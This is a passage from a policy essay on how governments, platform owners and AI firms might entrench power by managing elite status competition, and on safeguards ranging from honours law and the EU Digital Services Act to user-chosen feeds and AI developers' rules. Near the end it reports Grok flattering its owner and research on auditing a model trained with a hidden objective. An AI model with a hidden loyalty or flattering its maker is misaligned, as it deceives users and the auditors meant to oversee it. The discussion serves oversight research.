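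Anthropic's own process looked more routine by November. Organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through one programme for cybersecurity or another for the life sciences, and large customers could also use it through a security product. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model costs the same as the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology added to Fable. An ordinary software company therefore cannot get Mythos 5.2, but it may not be missing much.

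The reporting on these programmes describes no case in which officials or companies granted or refused access because of political loyalty, so any claim that they do is conjecture. But Newstex's *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* observes that the June order did not say how trusted partners would be chosen, so the same process could be used for either a real security review or favouritism.

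Secrecy can also help powerful companies without any political deal. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the framework were big, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

Model access has a serious flaw as a tool for weakening an elite, because it makes its holders more capable. A bank that finds its software flaws first is stronger for it. Access also quickly became less exclusive as the list grew from one bank and a few dozen other organisations to hundreds. Firms that don't get access can turn to open models, which anyone can download and run. The White House framework leaves these models out, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) names advanced Chinese ones among them.

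Access to AI could become a more powerful favour if a company kept a much stronger model for its own staff and let only a few outsiders consult it. A minister who had access when rivals did not would have good reason to keep the company happy, but the rivals would have equally good reason to join forces and demand access for everyone, or to shut the arrangement down.

### Whether anyone could still reverse it

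Checks on power could weaken even if nobody abolished them, because the people best placed to use them might be hoping for a favour. According to the legal commentary site Just Security, US courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system for AI models if the system had no plausible basis in law. But courts can act only if someone sues, and AI companies that depend on officials' goodwill for their next release, or are waiting for trusted-partner status, have a reason not to sue or complain. Courts would also have less to strike down if the scheme were formally voluntary.

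Public criticism does not depend on those companies. Combs (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, reported mounting opposition within days of the June restrictions. Stan reported that by September a coalition from the left and the right was demanding that the White House publish the framework. The framework was still secret a month later, but the critics had organised across party lines, which a successful contest for favour should prevent.

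Even if the checks weakened, the position would not necessarily be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing authority to AI permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic way of regaining influence, such as overruling the system, replacing it or using institutions that can revise the arrangement. The same test applies to a person who gains power by managing an elite.

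The leaders of an AI company currently fail this test. The US government suspended Anthropic's newest models three days after launch, and rivals sell similar products. A platform's owner is also vulnerable, since users can leave and legislators can regulate, although both become less likely if politicians fear losing their audience. An elected head of government would have to weaken elections and courts before honours could do much to entrench their position.

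An autocrat has fewer checks to overcome, and AI-run competition might help one reach the point where allies can no longer threaten rebellion. The argument for entrenchment is therefore strongest for a ruler who already has police, prisons and an army. Under such a ruler, it would also be hardest to show that the honours had replaced coercion.

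## Warning signs and safeguards

Judges, voters and customers can stop a ruler or company from entrenching itself through status competition only if they notice in time. Each of the five links should produce changes that outsiders can measure, but most of those changes can also have innocent causes.

### What to measure

| Link | Warning sign | How to measure it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
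| One grantor | One actor grants a growing share of the recognition that matters | Ask judges, scientists or officials which honours and invitations helped their careers most, and count who granted each | A small country may have only one academy |
| Visible and insecure rank | People rise or fall without explanation, especially after criticising the grantor | Record the rank or audience of a fixed group every month, along with what they said in public | Software faults, spam filters or a change in what readers want |
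| Costly competition | Keeping the same rank costs more each year | Track the hours and money people spend to hold the same post or audience | More competitors, or general inflation |
| Weaker ties among rivals | Independent associations shrink, and rivals sign fewer joint letters or lawsuits | Count members, meetings and joint actions | People may meet online instead, or simply disagree more |
| Loss of independent standing | People who leave lose their audience or career, or the grantor punishes them | Compare people who left with similar people who stayed | Leaving any large network is costly, even if nobody planned it that way |

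Grantors are hard to count because one may control another. Suppose that over ten years the five governors receive 12 honours from the ruler, 4 from a church and 4 from a university. The ruler's share is 60%, but if the ruler also chooses the head of the church, it is effectively 80%. Anyone measuring the ruler's share therefore needs to find out who appoints the leaders of each awarding body.

Unexplained changes of rank are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose researchers follow 10,000 accounts, and 1% of them lose half their audience in a normal month. If 200 of them criticised the platform's owner that month, about two of those critics should lose half their audience by chance. Assuming the losses are independent, three or more would do so in about one month in three, and ten or more in about one month in 20,000. Even if ten did, the critics might all have written about a subject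 that readers were tired of, so the researchers would need to compare them with people who wrote about the same subject without criticising the owner.

A platform's popularity alone can produce three of the five signs. When most of a profession joins one platform, its members get much of their recognition there, compete harder for attention, and lose more by leaving. Popularity does not explain why critics in particular lose rank, or why rivals stop cooperating elsewhere. Those two changes would be better evidence of managed status competition, but they are also the hardest to measure.

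A ruler who knows about the list can game it, for example by paying for a new literary prize and quietly choosing the jury, or by funding an association of governors that never disagrees with the palace. A count of prizes and associations would then rise even though they had become less independent overall.

### Applying the list to X

Reporters, regulators and researchers have studied X more closely than most platforms, but they have left large gaps.

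| Warning sign | What we know about X | What we don't know |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant grantor | The company controls badges and ranking, but politicians, journalists and scientists also get recognition elsewhere | What share of any profession's recognition comes from X |
| Unexplained changes of rank | Engineers reportedly boosted Elon Musk's posts in 2023, and hidden labels have limited other people's reach | Whether critics lose reach more often than similar users |
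| Rising cost of visibility | Paying users get a better place in replies, and the top US subscription rose from $16 a month in 2024 to $40 in 2025, when it also included more AI features | How much time and money people spend to keep the same audience |
| Decline of independent associations | No good measurements | Whether competing on X makes people less willing to act together |
| Penalties for leaving | In December 2022 the company banned users from promoting their accounts on several rival sites, then dropped the rule within days | How much audience and income people lose when they leave |

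A more recent incident shows how hard a single warning sign can be to interpret. After the European Commission fined X in December 2025, the company's head of product announced that X had banned the EU's advertising account. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he said the account had been used to try to exploit a software flaw to advertise falsely. X may have been punishing a regulator for doing its job, or it may ban every advertiser who exploits the flaw, in which case the timing was a coincidence. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how X treated other advertisers who did the same.

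The evidence shows that Musk, as the owner of X, has a lot of control over attention and some willingness to use it. It does not show that he has divided an elite, because nobody seems to have measured whether politicians or journalists who compete on X trust each other less.

### Limits on who can grant honours

The US Constitution bars the federal government and the states from granting titles of nobility. It also bars federal officeholders from accepting titles from foreign rulers unless Congress agrees. Alexander Hamilton, defending the Constitution in 1788, called the ban on granting titles a cornerstone of republican government.

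American governments have obeyed the constitutional ban on titles of nobility for more than two centuries, but it removes the honours least useful for managing an elite. A ruler cannot easily take away a hereditary title, so it gives its holder some independence. Presidents can still hand out medals, invitations and ambassadorships, and they can choose anyone for the Presidential Medal of Freedom. The ban's success is hard to judge, because elections, courts and a free press have also restrained presidents.

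Britain kept its titles and tried to stop prime ministers from selling them. David Lloyd George, who governed from 1916 to 1922, raised money for his political fund by selling honours through brokers. A knighthood reportedly cost about £10,000. In 1922 he nominated the mining magnate Joseph Robinson for a peerage, although a South African court had ordered Robinson to give up a secret profit he had made at his own company's expense. Robinson declined the peerage after a public outcry. The government then created a committee to vet political honours, and in 1925 Parliament made it a crime to buy or sell one.

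Prosecutors have won only one conviction under the 1925 act. In 1933 Maundy Gregory, one of Lloyd George's former brokers, admitted offering to obtain an honour for a naval officer in return for money and went to prison for two months. This could mean the law deters people. It could also mean the crime is nearly impossible to prove, since prosecutors need evidence that the two sides agreed on an exchange, and careful people leave that unsaid.

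The second explanation looks at least partly right. Mell, Radford and Thévoz (2015), in *Is There a Market for Peerages?*, found far more large donors among nominees for the House of Lords between 2005 and 2014 than chance could explain. This does not prove that anyone sold a peerage, since party leaders may nominate donors because they know and admire them. But the law clearly did not end the link between donations and honours.

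An independent committee can help block an honour without proving a crime. In 2005 and 2006 the House of Lords Appointments Commission objected to several of Tony Blair's nominees for peerages, businessmen who had made undisclosed loans to his party. They did not get their peerages at the time. Police investigated for more than a year, and prosecutors charged nobody. But the commission only gives advice. In December 2020 Boris Johnson became the first prime minister to overrule it when he gave a peerage to Peter Cruddas, a former treasurer of the Conservative Party.

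When a committee takes over granting status, ambitious people may start courting its members, and a ruler who picks those members can keep control while appearing to give it up. Fixed terms for members and published reasons for decisions make this easier to spot, though detailed reasons can embarrass people who were turned down.

Rulers have more trouble controlling honours that people receive from their peers. In 1980 the Soviet government sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile for his dissent and took away his state honours, including three Hero of Socialist Labour awards. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose members elected one another by secret ballot, never expelled him. After the imprisoned journalist Carl von Ossietzky won the Nobel Peace Prize, Hitler forbade Germans in 1937 to accept Nobel prizes and created a German prize to replace them. Three German scientists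 who won Nobel prizes over the next two years had to decline them but received their medals after the war.

Sakharov kept his standing among scientists but stayed in exile until 1986. Independent standing can therefore survive a hostile ruler without restraining that ruler much. Members of a profession may also favour their friends when they give awards, or keep out newcomers with unfamiliar ideas.

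### What EU law requires of large platforms

The Digital Services Act, an EU law adopted in 2022, places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must disclose the main criteria behind their rankings and offer at least one feed that does not use *profiling*, the use of personal data to predict what people want. They must also assess the risks their systems create for society, pay for a yearly outside audit and give researchers access to data. The law bans designs that deceive users. An owner could still promote a friend without breaking these rules, but other people would be more likely to find out.

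The European Commission, which enforces these duties, fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. The Commission objected to the paid blue badge because it deceived users and exposed them to impersonation and other scams (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X also kept an unreliable archive of advertisements. Its third breach was obstructing researchers who wanted its data (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X challenged the decision in court but had paid the fine by March 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation*).

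The badge was slow to change after the fine. X proposed changes in March 2026, and a Commission spokesman said officials would assess them (AFP, *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU*, 2026). In late July, Samyn and Rossetti, writing for the European consumer group BEUC, complained in *Renting credibility* (2026) that X had changed the badge's meaning but not its appearance. They also want X to change how its algorithm treats the badge. A clearer label would tell users that someone had paid, but paying users could still appear higher in the replies.

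Researchers are also still waiting for the data access X promised. X agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop forbidding them to collect it automatically. The Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, considered X's overall plan insufficient, partly because of how X proposed to audit it. The Commission still accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points, according to its press release *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then commission an audit, so nobody can properly judge the results before 2027.

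The Commission's most relevant case may be its investigation of how X manages the risks of its ranking system. It opened the investigation in December 2023 and extended it in January 2026, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission's larger fines were for online shops that failed to deal with the risk of illegal products. It fined Temu €200 million in May, according to PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (2026), and AliExpress €550 million in July, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). In November it made a preliminary finding against TikTok's feed over repeated exposure to videos that could harm mental health, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’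 feed in breach*. None of these decisions is about an owner who uses ranking to reward allies or punish critics.

### Risk assessments and outside audits

A company that assesses its own risks has a reason to play them down. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the finding.

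*Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compares what Meta and TikTok told European regulators with internal data from American lawsuits. Both companies listed screen-time tools, parental controls and reminders to take a break among their protections, but often fewer than 2% of the minors on the platform used them. A regulator who read only the official assessments could have counted these tools as working safeguards.

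Outside audits should catch such problems, but the early ones were poor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which accounting firms published in 2024. The firms used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and inspecting a system at one moment. These methods are less suited to ranking systems, which keep changing, than to financial records.

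TikTok's auditors admitted they lacked the evidence to tell whether the feed options had worked properly all year, and gave the company a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors gave a positive one after checking that the options influenced the feed, but they did not report by how much. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the platforms differ. Solarova and colleagues point out that candid auditors reached worse verdicts than auditors who made unsupported claims. Platforms pay for their own audits, so an auditor that wants to be hired again may have a reason to admit less.

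Solarova and colleagues suggest testing platforms from the outside instead, using simulated users whose behaviour researchers control. An auditor could create 1,000 accounts with the same interests, have half of them follow critics of the owner, and compare how often each group sees the critics' posts. This would directly test for unexplained changes of rank. But a platform might detect the fake accounts and treat them differently, and results from January may be a poor guide to the ranking in June. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports significant gaps between the ranking criteria that platforms document and what outside researchers can observe.

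### Feeds without profiling

*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands in September 2025, shortly before a national election. Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed without profiling, but both apps returned to the profiled feed when a user closed the app or moved to another section. In October the court ordered Meta to make the option easier to find and to remember each user's choice. The ruling contradicted the apps' auditors, who had concluded about a year earlier that users could directly and easily choose their preferred feed.

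Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months, but made them for most Dutch users in about three. About 4% of users waited until at least mid-March 2026, which Meta attributed to technical problems. In March, an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken procedural objections to the Dutch Supreme Court, so the changes may not last. They also apply only in the Netherlands. The DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found that access to such feeds was limited on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, has filed a complaint about YouTube.

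Reliable figures on how many people use these feeds are hard to find. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to study how often users switch. In a 2024 poll published by the campaign group People vs Big Tech, 61% of EU citizens wanted profiling-based feeds turned off (*Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*). But people often don't change a setting even when they say they want to. A quarter of Gauthier and colleagues' participants already used X's chronological feed, but they were paid volunteers and may not be typical.

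The same experiment suggested that switching may also come too late for people who already follow accounts the algorithm introduced them to. So a feed without profiling may protect new users better than long-time users of the ranked feed.

### Objections to regulating ranking

Ranking posts is a form of editing, and a government that controls editors can silence its critics. ADF International calls the Digital Services Act a censorship law and supports X's appeal (*X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court*, 2026). The badge decision is a weak example of censorship, because it concerned a misleading symbol and left people free to post what they liked. The objection is stronger when a regulator wants to change the feed itself. The law firm Slaughter and May asks whether the Commission may force a platform to redesign itself if the redesign could destroy its value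 to creators and advertisers. A similar law would face a harder test in the United States, where the Supreme Court treated platforms' curation of their main feeds as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

Disclosure interferes less with editorial freedom, but publishing the criteria helps spammers and others game the ranking. Giving researchers access to data also creates privacy risks. TikTok has argued that the EU's demands put the DSA in tension with EU privacy law, according to Lexology PRO's *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*.

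Regulators can also become grantors, because national authorities decide which researchers get "vetted" status and which organisations become "trusted flaggers". Platforms must handle trusted flaggers' reports of illegal content first. A researcher who needs data may hesitate to criticise the authority that approves the application. The Commission also chooses which companies to investigate. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, asks on what grounds the Commission enforces some duties but not the right to a feed without profiling. Fabbri mentions pressure from the Trump administration as one possible reason for the Commission's caution, but notes that this does not fully explain it, since the EU has imposed large fines on American companies.

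Private lawsuits reduce the danger because they can proceed even if a regulator stays silent. Bits of Freedom got Meta to change its apps before the Commission had issued detailed guidance. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues more broadly for dividing power over AI among several institutions that can check one another. The argument is conceptual and limited to liberal democracies with market economies, where such institutions already exist.

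### Letting users choose who ranks

A platform could also let users choose a ranking service run by someone else. Researchers call such a service *middleware* because it sits between the platform and the user. On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed that other people can use, so a newspaper, a trade union and a group of scientists can each rank the same posts differently. An owner who wanted to hide a critic's posts would then have to do so in many feeds at once.

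Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension for X showed that the technology works. But open systems can also become concentrated. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf et al., 2024) found that a single outside service hosted most of Bluesky's custom feeds. That service's operators could gain some of the power that the design was meant to spread.

Alternative rankings offer limited protection when few people use them. If an owner's boost would reach a million people and 5% of them have switched to other rankings, it still reaches 950,000. The option to switch could do more to deter abuse, because an owner who abuses the default ranking gives people a reason to leave it. But that only works if users notice the abuse, and most people in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment did not notice that their feeds had changed.

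An AI assistant could save users the effort of choosing their own feeds, but the company that makes it might favour its own friends or products. *Agentic AI* cites research showing that Amazon's recommendations favoured the company's own brands over comparable products from other sellers. Independent ranking services also need money, and those funded by advertising have the same incentive as the platform to keep people scrolling.

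### Rules for AI developers

In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares the model to soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part in a coup. The model should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or other checks still apply to them, and whether they are acting openly. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life.

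Such rules are hard to apply to managed status competition. A request to help cancel an election looks suspicious, but a ruler who wants to divide the five governors could make requests that each look like ordinary office work, asking one assistant to summarise their speeches, another to estimate what each of them wants, and a third to write a citation for the First Governor. Granting a title is also legal. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-purpose models and says some specialised models do not fully fit it, so a model built for one customer could follow different rules.

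Internal logs could reveal a pattern that no single conversation shows. A useful log would record who changed a model's training or instructions, who approved the change, and who used the company's strongest models for what purpose. The people whose conduct is logged must not be able to edit the log, and someone independent of them has to read it. Records of what officials ask an assistant would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate those officials, so the company would have to restrict access to the logs and delete old entries after a time.

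Dividing authority over a model makes secret changes harder. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that had bypassed its review process. It then published the instructions and promised checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

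Those measures could not settle a later dispute directly about status. In November 2025, Grok produced answers that ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers, including one that called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed users for manipulating the chatbot with their questions. Outsiders could read the published instructions but could not inspect the training, which might also have caused the flattery.

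Outsiders can check whether a public model follows its published rules by testing it with many different requests, but they usually cannot see a company's logs, its unreleased models or its exceptions for particular customers. They may also miss a hidden loyalty that appears only in special circumstances. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A test with four teams is only suggestive, but it supports giving independent auditors more access than customers get.

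Rules against illegitimate power also give the company a political role, because someone has to decide which governments and movements are legitimate. The company could use that discretion to help its allies. Sharing this authority reduces the risk but slows decisions, which matters when engineers need to fix a dangerous fault quickly.

### Ranking the safeguards by evidence

There is no good evidence yet on whether any of these measures stops a ruler or company from dividing an elite. The table instead ranks them by how strong the evidence is that they limit a grantor's control or expose its misuse.

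| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specific duties that courts enforce | Meta changed its Dutch apps in about three months | The effect on users is unknown |
| 2 | Recognition from peers | Sakharov kept his place in the academy after losing his state honours | A few striking cases without a comparison group |
| 3 | Independent honours committees | Objections in 2005 and 2006 kept several lenders out of the House of Lords | A prime minister can overrule them |
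| 4 | Research by independent outsiders | Experiments have measured what ranking changes do to users | Platforms can obstruct access to data |
| 5 | User-chosen ranking | Bluesky's feeds and browser extensions work | Most users may keep the default |
| 6 | Bans on titles or on selling honours | The US ban has held, and Britain has convicted one broker | Rulers can use other honours, and sales are hard to prove |
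| 7 | Risk assessments and audits that platforms pay for | One early audit openly reported its limits | Companies can pass with little evidence |
| 8 | AI developers' rules, logs and divided authority | Outsiders can test public models | Outsiders can rarely see the logs or internal models |

Some measures rank low only because information is missing. The measures for AI could move up the list if developers let independent auditors read their logs and inspect their training data. Meta could help answer the question about feeds by publishing how many people in the Netherlands and neighbouring countries kept the feed without profiling, before and after January 2026. The 4% of users who got the new design late could serve as a second comparison group if Meta chose them at random.
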